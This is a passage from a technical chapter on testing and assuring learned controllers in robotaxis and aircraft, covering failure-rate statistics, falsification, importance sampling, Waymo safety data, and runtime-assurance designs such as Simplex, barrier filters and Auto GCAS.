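Engineers can test a car driven by an end-to-end learned model without knowing how the model works inside. They drive the car, or simulate driving it, and count the failures. This tests the whole system, including the parts that no proof covers, but ruling out rare failures takes an enormous number of trials.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Once this chance drops to 5%, a clean record would be surprising for any system with a failure rate of $p$ or more, so engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. The number of trials this takes is

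$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of trials takes 299 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 4.7 billion hours if one failure occurs. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years of continuous driving for one vehicle, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000.

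The trials also have to represent real use. Driving a car past the same school bus 299 times on the same dry afternoon is closer to one trial than to 299.

Simulation greatly shortens testing. Ten thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours of driving in about four months. But a clean record would apply only to the simulated car. To extend it to the real one, engineers would need to know that the simulator accurately reproduces events that happen once in a billion hours, and nobody has enough recordings of such events to check.

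### When the software changes midway

A fleet might drive two billion hours without a failure, then another billion without a failure after its developer retrains the network. The three billion hours support a claim about the average failure rate over the whole period, but they do not show that the new version meets the target. The new version's billion hours only support an upper limit of about three failures per billion hours.

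Hours from before the update still count as evidence if engineers can bound how much the update raised the failure rate. If they can justify the claim that the rate at most doubled, each old hour is worth half a new one. The fleet then has the equivalent of two billion hours, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5 per billion hours. Such a bound is hard to justify for a neural network because retraining usually changes every weight, whereas engineers can trace which functions changed in hand-written code.

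Replaying recorded drives through a new version of the driving software is a good way to catch obvious mistakes. But the replay stops being realistic as soon as the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, because the recording no longer matches what the cameras would have seen.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes the engineer Phil Koopman's suggestion that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. The robotaxi company Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, saying that this is common in road safety research and that splitting the data weakens the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring whether the fleet has reduced crashes so far. The safety of the current software is a separate question, for which Waymo says it relies on tests of each release.

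### Scoring how close a run came to failing

A test that only passes or fails wastes information, because a car that stops 20 m short of a lorry and one that stops 20 cm short get the same result. Signal temporal logic (STL) lets engineers do better. It is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and it comes with a robustness score, $\rho$, that measures how comfortably a run met its requirement. The basic statements have the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $x(t)$ is the system's state at time $t$. Larger formulas combine them, and the score follows the same structure:

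$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f \ge 0,\; t) &= f(x(t))\\
\rho(\text{not } \varphi,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi,\; t) &= \min\bigl(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\bigr)\\
\rho(\text{always}_{[a,b]}\, \varphi,\; t) &= \min_{s \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s)\\
\rho(\text{eventually}_{[a,b]}\, \varphi,\; t) &= \max_{s \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s)
\end{aligned}$$

A positive score means that the run met the requirement, and a negative score means that it did not. The cruise control's gap rule becomes

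$$\text{always}_{[0,5]}\;\bigl(x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} - 10 - 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}} \ge 0\bigr),$$

so its score is the smallest margin, in metres, at any moment in the 5 s. Take again the car that holds its speed at 30.2 m/s whatever the car ahead does. From the least favourable start, its margin is 26.7 m at first and 14.7 m after 5 s. The second figure is the lowest in the run, so the score is 14.7.

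Falsification is an automated search for a run with a negative score. Suppose the search may change how hard the lead car brakes:

| Lead car's braking | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 14.7 |
| 3 m/s² | 4.5 |
| 3.5 m/s² | −0.7 |

The first two runs both pass, but the score falls by about 10 from the first to the second. A program that extends a straight line through the two scores predicts a failure just above 3.4 m/s², and the third run confirms it. The two pass results alone would not have indicated whether to try harder braking or, say, a different starting speed.

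Real searches vary dozens of quantities at once, and the score rarely changes linearly with them. The score can also mislead when a requirement combines different units, such as a gap in metres and a comfort limit in m/s², because the "and" rule takes the smaller number whatever its unit. A comfort margin of 0.5 would hide a gap margin of 15, and the gap would not guide the search until someone rescaled the two. With a camera in the loop, the score can stay high as the light fades, then drop sharply without warning when the network stops detecting the car ahead.

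The search that found conditions in which Boeing's TaxiNet aircraft left the runway is an example of falsification. The ARCH competition has a separate category for falsification tools, which compares how many simulated runs they need to find a violation. A violation proves that the system can break its requirement, at least in simulation. A thousand runs without a violation are encouraging, but they cannot be converted into a failure rate. The $3/p$ rule does not apply, because the search chose its runs deliberately instead of drawing them at random from normal use.

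### Scenarios from handbooks and crash reports

A search can vary details of a scenario, such as the lead car's braking, but someone has to come up with the scenario first. Language models can help with this. In *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the Texas driving handbook, and it translated the rules into a small formal language for describing scenes. Their software checked the descriptions and turned them into scripts for the CARLA simulator. Each of the three driving systems they tested broke a basic rule. One failed to stop at a stop sign, Autoware hit the vehicle in front, and the third did not react to a pedestrian crossing the road.

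The intermediate formal language matters because a language model can misinterpret a rule, and engineers can check a short structured description more easily than a simulator script. It also lets them trace a failed test back to the rule it came from. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 agenda describes a second tool, SAFE, which takes an accident report, including any sketch of the road, and reconstructs the crash scene so that testers can repeat or vary it.

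Test scenarios drawn from handbooks and crash reports cover written rules and mistakes human drivers have already made. They are unlikely to include mistakes that only a machine would make, such as discarding a pedestrian's past positions when her label changes. They also don't show how often each situation occurs, so passing all of them does not give a failure rate.

### Making rare events common

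To estimate a failure rate from a manageable number of runs, engineers can make dangerous situations more frequent and correct for it afterwards. This is called importance sampling. If situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in real traffic and $Q(x)$ in the test, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf 1_f(x)\,P(x) = \sum_x \mathbf 1_f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x).$$

So testers draw situations from $Q$ and count each failure with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$. Say that a lead car brakes violently once in a million encounters, and the testers make it do so once in ten. Each violent case then has a weight of one in 100,000. If 1,000 runs produce 20 crashes, all of them in violent cases, the estimated crash rate is

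$$\frac{20 \times 10^{-5}}{1000} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

per encounter. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to see 20 crashes.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this on a much larger scale in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. Starting from recordings of ordinary driving, they trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They then put a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, where it reacted to the simulated traffic. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

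The estimate is only as accurate as $P$. If violent braking is three times as common as the testers think, crashes will also be three times as common as they estimate. Measuring a one-in-a-million event takes many millions of recorded encounters. But the recordings are of human drivers, not the system under test, so they stay valid after a software update, at least until robotaxis become common enough to change how people drive. This is a big advantage over test miles.

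A worse error occurs when the system fails in situations that the testers did not make more common. If the car's real weakness is gentle braking in low sun, the 1,000 runs may never include it. The estimate will then be too low, and the results won't reveal the problem.

Another method, called splitting, needs no list of dangerous situations. It uses the robustness score to approach failure in stages. Testers take the lowest-scoring tenth of runs, generate new runs from those, keep the lowest tenth again, and so on. If it takes six stages to reach a negative score, the estimated failure probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate would be good to within roughly a quarter under ideal conditions. Plain sampling would need nearly 20 million runs for the same accuracy. Splitting works badly when the score stays high until just before a failure, as with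 the camera that suddenly stops detecting the car ahead.

### What a coverage figure counts

Testers also want to know what their tests have missed. In ordinary software, they measure coverage as the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests have run, so an untested line is an obvious gap. For neural networks, researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated.

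A test can activate every hidden neuron in a network and still miss a violation. For example, the three-neuron network from the chapter on proofs has the output $y = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-0.5)$. The single test $x = 1$ activates both hidden neurons, so their coverage is 100%, and the output is 0. If the requirement were that $y$ stays below 0.4, that test would pass, although the network breaks the requirement at $x = 0.5$. The output depends on the combination of the neurons' values, which a count of active neurons ignores.

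Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which raising neuron coverage did not necessarily expose more faults. Testers would learn little about a car even from a better measure of the same kind, because it doesn't account for speeds, brakes or other road users. Zheng and colleagues want coverage to count situations instead. Testers would record the objects, relationships, changes of state and known hazards they have exercised, along with the cases near the limits of a component's contract.

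There are usually too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Ten conditions with five values each, such as five kinds of weather and five kinds of road, make nearly ten million combinations. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes at least 25 scenarios and in practice a few dozen. In the Tempe crash, a pedestrian was pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk in the dark. A set of tests could include every pair of those conditions without ever combining all of them. Full coverage also applies only to the conditions testers have listed, and Uber's software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

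### When a simulator is good enough

A simulator that is credible for one purpose can be useless for another. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared a simulator with a real small car. The simulator was fairly good for testing a planner that received the obstacles' true positions, but bad for testing the perception software that had to detect the obstacles.

To judge whether a simulation is credible enough for a decision, engineers pick the quantity the decision depends on, repeat some simulated runs on a track or road, and compare the differences with the margin they are relying on. Suppose a simulated car stops 3 m short of a pedestrian. If matched track runs with a dummy end within 1 m of the predictions, the simulated pass is believable. If the simulated car had stopped only 0.5 m short, an error of 1 m could have hidden a collision, so the same simulator could not have shown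 that the car passes. The comparison also has to cover the conditions of interest, since a match at 30 mph on a dry track is weak evidence of accuracy at 60 mph in rain.

Comparisons between simulated and real runs are subject to the same statistics as any other test. Eight matched runs with no disagreement show only that the simulator is wrong less than about 31% of the time, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 matched runs with no disagreement. Engineers have the fewest real runs for the most dangerous situations, which are the ones they most want to simulate.

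Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Replacing a speeding or drunk driver with any software that obeys the speed limit would prevent many of these crashes, so the second result is more informative. However, it depends on how accurately the researchers reconstructed the last few seconds before each crash.

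Falsification makes simulator errors matter more because it selects the scenarios in which errors make the system look least safe. Suppose the true margin is 3 m in all of 10,000 scenarios, and the simulator's error is random with a standard deviation of 1 m. The largest error in the unsafe direction will typically be about 3.9 m, so the search will report a collision that could not happen. Engineers can catch these false alarms by repeating the reported failures on a track. They will miss real failures that the simulator shows as passes, because nobody repeats the runs that passed. Repeating a random sample of passes would help, though it would find only common errors.

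### 271 million miles without a driver

Driving in real traffic avoids simulator error. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo's published comparison, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. About half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have are front-to-rear collisions.

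*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing by miles is not enough to make such a comparison fair, because the result also depends on where and how each group drives. Waymo takes the human figure from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

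The best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report, so the researchers read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

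| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All cities, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| All cities, Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| San Francisco, human drivers | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| San Francisco, Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Reduction | 90% | 76% |

The two studies' estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ by more than a factor of five, probably because Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the busiest streets, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. The reduction is large under either estimate. The studies are not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. Other companies cannot be checked in a similar way because they do not publish their driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

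Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, one of the researchers behind the accelerated track tests, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. He also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Koopman pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, so there are fewer people on board to injure. Teoh and colleagues likewise found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the driverless crashes they studied had no occupants. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate even when the cars are empty, and that crashes in which they inflated fell by 95%. This answers Koopman's point fairly well, but Liu's objection about slow streets still stands because both studies leave out freeways and neither separates the remaining roads by speed limit.

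Another complaint is that remote staff help the cars in confusing situations. The crash figures therefore describe the cars and the staff together, though this does not invalidate them.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same city streets. But that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a system "safe".

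### Why the miles say little about deaths

Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, according to Zipper. At that rate, there would be about 3.4 deaths in 271 million miles. The chance of seeing none would be $e^{-3.4}$, or about 3%, so a record with no deaths would just about have shown that Waymo was better than average. A record with one death would not have shown this, because average drivers would have one death or none about 15% of the time.

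Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by January 2026, when the published total was 127 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either. That is about one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted is a higher rate than the national average. But with only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one in 18 million miles to one in 525 million. The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths rather than crashes. These numbers are weak evidence either way, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare deaths.

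A dispute in New York shows how easily small counts mislead. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) writes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that in one of those crashes, a Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of them bumped an empty Waymo. Miller says this crash makes up a third of the statistical case, which implies there were only three crashes. With so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

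Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take around two billion miles. That seems about right if Waymo's true rate is half the average. Average drivers would have about 25 deaths over that distance and Waymo 12 or 13, a difference that would usually be distinguishable from chance. A smaller improvement would take far longer to detect, and the software will have changed many times by then.

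Serious injuries are more common than deaths and may help predict them, but the relationship could differ for robotaxis. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, five of the 33 occupied Waymo cars had at least one unbelted occupant.

### The freeway suspension of November 2026

The 82% figure does not cover freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public in late 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past signs into closed ramps and lanes several times. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the car either failed to recognise the construction zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second is a planning error, which better perception alone would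 not have fixed.

Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports. Nobody was hurt, and no car hit anything. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

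This is consistent with the crash figures, because a table of crashes leaves out a car driving at speed towards road workers unless it hits someone. A good record on city streets is also not evidence about how the cars handle freeway closures. Any tests Waymo ran before July did not reveal that the problem would return. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests that a fleet's failures are not independent. The cars run similar software, so a scene that causes one to fail will probably cause others to fail.

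To return, Waymo has to give the department evidence that its cars can handle construction zones safely. Testing can show a good deal about a claim this narrow. If the cars met about 300 varied closures, on a track or with a safety driver, and entered none of them, that would show that they enter fewer than one in a hundred. But if the fleet met 1,000 closures a week, a rate of one in a hundred would mean ten incursions a week. Showing that the fleet would have fewer than one a year would take about 156,000 encounters without an incursion, or three years of driving at that pace with no change to the software.

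## Can a monitor and a backup controller stand in for proof?

When a developer retrains a network, earlier proofs about it and test miles driven with it lose much of their value. Runtime assurance is an attempt to avoid this. Engineers leave the learned controller unverified and add a monitor that hands control to a simple, verified backup when danger is near. The monitor and backup don't change when the network does, so in principle their verification stays valid.

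### A controller, a backup and a switch

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". In this architecture, a decision module chooses between an unverified high-performance controller and a verified backup.

The decision module has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. An admissible state is also recoverable if the backup can keep the system within the limits from then on. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is admissible, but it isn't recoverable because no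 brakes could stop the car in time.

For a car approaching a parked lorry, the recoverable set is easy to write down. If the backup brakes at $b$, a car with speed $v$ and remaining distance $d$ can stop in time when

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 30 m/s with $b = 6$ m/s², that is 75 m. The decision module must apply this test to the next state, because by the time the car has left the recoverable set it is too late. If the learned controller requests an acceleration $a$ for the next period $T$, the module passes the command on only if

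$$d - vT - \tfrac12 aT^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

Suppose the lorry is 80 m away, $T$ is 0.1 s and the network keeps requesting an acceleration of 2 m/s². After one period the car would have 77.0 m left and need 76.0 m to stop, so the module allows the command. After a second period it would have 74.0 m left and need 77.0 m, so the module rejects the command and the backup brakes. The car stops about 1 m short of the lorry. Every command the module allows leads to a recoverable state, and the backup keeps the car in a recoverable state. The car therefore never hits the lorry, whatever the network requests.

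A switching threshold of 75 m assumes that the monitor reacts instantly. If it takes half a second to detect the danger, the car travels another 15 m before braking, so the threshold has to be 90 m. With a 75 m threshold, the car would start braking 60 m from the lorry and hit it at about 13 m/s. Even 90 m is enough only if the car doesn't speed up during the delay. If the network accelerates the car at 2 m/s² for that half second, the threshold has to be about 95 m.

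An aircraft has too many state variables for such a short formula. Its computer can instead simulate the backup controller from the next state and check that the aircraft reaches some condition known to be safe, such as circling at a fixed height. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method works better in a changing environment than a region computed in advance, but that long predictions are more sensitive to noise.

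### Filters and shields

A Simplex switch lets the car drive at full speed towards the lorry and then brakes as hard as it can. A control-barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It uses a barrier function much like the certificates in the chapter on proofs, here the spare stopping distance $h = d - v^2/2b$, and limits how fast $h$ may shrink. The rule is $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a number the designer picks. For the car this works out as

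$$a \;\le\; b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 30 m/s, the limits are as follows:

| Distance to the lorry | Spare distance $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 135 m | 60 m | 6 m/s² |
| 105 m | 30 m | 0 |
| 90 m | 15 m | −3 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the network's command is within the limit, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest allowed command. This reduces performance somewhat, since the car has to start slowing before it strictly needs to.

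Shields apply the same idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. A shield checks each proposed action against a safety rule and blocks any that would break it, including during training, when the controller still makes many mistakes. The alternative, penalising unsafe actions in the training score, discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the controller will avoid them. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining a shield that corrects individual actions with a switch that takes over when the assumptions behind the learned controller fail.

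### Monitoring for danger and for unfamiliar inputs

These methods all monitor the physical state, such as distance and speed. Other monitors check whether the network's input resembles its training data. A common method records the network's internal values for each training input, measures how many standard deviations a new input's values lie from their average, and raises an alarm above some threshold. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call checking that inputs fit the intended distribution an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data.

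Such monitors have to detect slow changes as well as sudden ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse with plants gradually growing around a farm robot.

A robot can fumble an ordinary cup and succeed in a kitchen unlike any in its training data, so unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested whether five standard unfamiliarity scores could predict the failures of π0.5, a vision-language-action model that succeeded in 40.3% of its attempts on one benchmark. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. A coin toss would get 50%. The five scores achieved between 54% and 64% on familiar tasks and between 55% and 70% on new ones. On a real robot, one of them achieved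 between 63% and 78%.

Monitors that watch the robot's behaviour may do better. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that detects failures early with a more accurate one, and only the combination was reliable across tasks. The early signal is good at detecting when a robot keeps retrying the same action.

Detectors score higher when the task is to recognise abnormal conditions rather than to predict failure. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports that, with the threshold set to detect 95% of abnormal cases, its detector correctly passed up to 96% of normal cases on an autonomous vessel and 94% on a mobile robot. But abnormal cases are rare in use. If one case in 1,000 is abnormal, a monitor with the vessel's figures gives about 42 false alarms for every real one.

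*RAPT* (2026), which monitors a humanoid robot 50 times a second, sets a much stricter limit of one false alarm per 200 episodes. (A 0.5% false-alarm rate per check, rather than per episode, would mean a false alarm every four seconds on average.) In simulation, its detection rate at that limit was 34 percentage points higher than the best rival's. Several rivals separated normal from abnormal cases reasonably well overall but missed many more abnormal cases at this limit.

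The threshold is based on limited data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores from normal runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. Under conformal prediction, guaranteeing a 95% limit takes at least 19 runs, so the real task has too few.

Detection also takes time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a detector that adds up evidence over successive predictions of how traffic will move. Its average delay was 8.2 steps with an exact description of the change to look for, and 12.4 steps without one. The false-alarm rate stayed stable. At ten steps a second, a car moving at 30 m/s would travel about 37 m in 12.4 steps, half its braking distance.

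### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Here, the unverified controller is the pilot. The computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

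In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* (2026) reports that it has also saved three F-22s. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Technicians are still expanding and upgrading it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

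Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. They used the results to define a nuisance recovery as one that began more than 1.5 s before the last possible moment.

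Auto GCAS shows that a monitor and a simple backup can save lives in service, but its monitor has an easier task than one on a robotaxi. The aircraft carries a map of the terrain, which doesn't move, while a car has to detect pedestrians with its sensors because no map made in advance can show where they will be.

### ASTM F3269

In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a design practice for applying this approach to aircraft. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual development evidence for functions that are hard to certify. Its examples include a machine-learning autopilot.

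*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft of the standard's second edition. In the draft, an input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch selects either the complex function or a recovery function. These added parts must all meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If the complex function is a neural network that could cause a fatal crash, the monitor needs the most rigorous development evidence, but the network does not.

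The practice also requires designers to list the conditions in which they want the complex function to work, such as speeds and sensor ranges. Every listed condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, designers must develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

In one example from the German Aerospace Center, an unmanned cargo aircraft ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area. This is acceptable because the area is unpopulated. The pilot is a second backup for the machine-learning autopilot and can disconnect it or take the controls.

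ASTM expects the practice to let developers upgrade the complex function with few changes to the approval, and use parts such as automotive computers that lack aviation paperwork. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software, which engineers have to address separately.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that this design ensures that any unexpected behavior by the learned component has no impact on safety. The mathematics supports this claim, provided that the monitor knows the true state.

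A car's monitor may not have the information it needs to detect a hazard. If a camera network fails to detect a parked lorry and the monitor gets its distances from that network, the monitor will not brake for the lorry. Zheng and colleagues accept that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system's interfaces expose the relevant information. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might help, but only if the lorry also looks unusual. The National Academies also warn that nobody can fully check such a detector before deployment.

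Defenders reply that the monitor should have its own perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, on the grounds that different algorithms or sensors share fewer causes of failure. For example, a simple lidar check for anything solid in the lane would not need to recognise a lorry. It would probably also brake for some harmless objects, and both systems could still fail in fog. F3269 bars the monitor from using unassured data without checks, but a consistency check detects impossible values more easily than a plausible but false image of an empty road.

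### When there is nowhere safe to go

The argument for Simplex also requires a backup that can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a fast lane creates a new hazard. An aeroplane can circle, but only until its fuel runs low, and some spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit. A humanoid robot halfway through a step may have no safe option that a simple controller could carry out. Even a sensible fallback can be wrong for the situation, as when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

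The defenders answer with the coverage rule, which forbids a system from operating where it has no safe fallback. The rule keeps the argument sound, but it may rule out the conditions for which the developer wanted a learned controller.

A backup controller that is too complex to verify can still be used if its plans are checked as the system runs. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), the untrusted backup proposes a complete escape path, and a checker accepts the path only if it is safe. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the last path that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checker still has to predict the future reliably, which is much harder when the other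 vehicles are not cooperating.

### Switching back and forth

A monitor that returns control as soon as the danger passes may have to take it back almost immediately. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 7 m/s² rather than the assumed 6. At 30 m/s, each 0.1 s of braking adds about 0.5 m of spare distance, while each 0.1 s of acceleration at 2 m/s² uses up 4 m. The car could therefore brake for 0.8 s, speed up for 0.1 s and brake again. This rapid switching, called chattering, doesn't break the distance guarantee, but it wears out the brakes and alarms the passengers, and a driver behind might not cope with it.

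The usual remedy is to keep the backup in control until the car has stopped or regained a comfortable margin. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional design stays in control forever. The paper's version returns control to the learned controller when it is safe and uses the incident to retrain it, which should make later interventions rarer.

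Hobbs and colleagues recommend barrier filters as a smoother alternative that eliminates chatter. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a drawback of safety filters and favors Simplex instead. Both may be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory can still chatter when its measurements are noisy or its updates are slow.

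### A backup verified against a model

The 75 m stopping distance assumes that the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 m. If the monitor switched to the backup controller 75 m from the lorry, the car would hit it at about 17 m/s, even though the monitor and backup had both worked as designed.

Engineers can build the uncertainty into the switching condition, for example by requiring that the backup succeed for every deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s². The car then has to switch at 112.5 m even on a dry road, or 127.5 m with the half-second delay. The allowance $w$ for model mismatch poses the same dilemma. Runtime assurance has one advantage here, because a car that can measure the road's grip can update the switching distance as it drives.

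The monitor and backup controller can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the backup and the decision module run on the same computer, one hardware fault could disable everything. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", and the usual answer is to keep the checker simple enough for conventional verification. They advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the job alone, because it adds cost and more parts that can fail.

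### How much the learned controller still matters

Hobbs and colleagues also write that runtime assurance does not replace "some level of confidence" in the primary controller. One reason is that a monitor enforces only the rules its designers gave it. A monitor that prevents collisions with lorries won't stop the car from passing a school bus. The other reason is that the monitor and backup can fail too, so the system's failure rate still depends on how often the primary controller gets into danger. If a learned controller gets into danger once every 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one of every 10,000 such situations, the whole system fails once in a million hours. That is 1,000 times too often for a target of one failure in a billion hours.

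With the same monitor, the system would meet the target if the learned controller got into danger only once every 100,000 hours. By the $3/p$ rule, showing that the controller is this safe takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous situation, and showing that the monitor is good enough takes about 30,000 dangerous situations without a failure. Both are hard, but far more practical than three billion hours of driving.

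The calculation works only if engineers measure the monitor's failure rate in the kinds of danger this controller gets into. A retrained network may get into danger more often, or in fog that also impairs the monitor, so engineers still need to retest the learned controller after an update.

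## How does aviation approve a learned component?

A civil aircraft with a learned component cannot carry passengers until a regulator accepts the developer's evidence, whatever mixture of proofs, tests and monitors that evidence comes from. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both rely heavily on standards from industry committees, which wrote the current ones for systems that people design by hand.

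### Where learning breaks the existing standards

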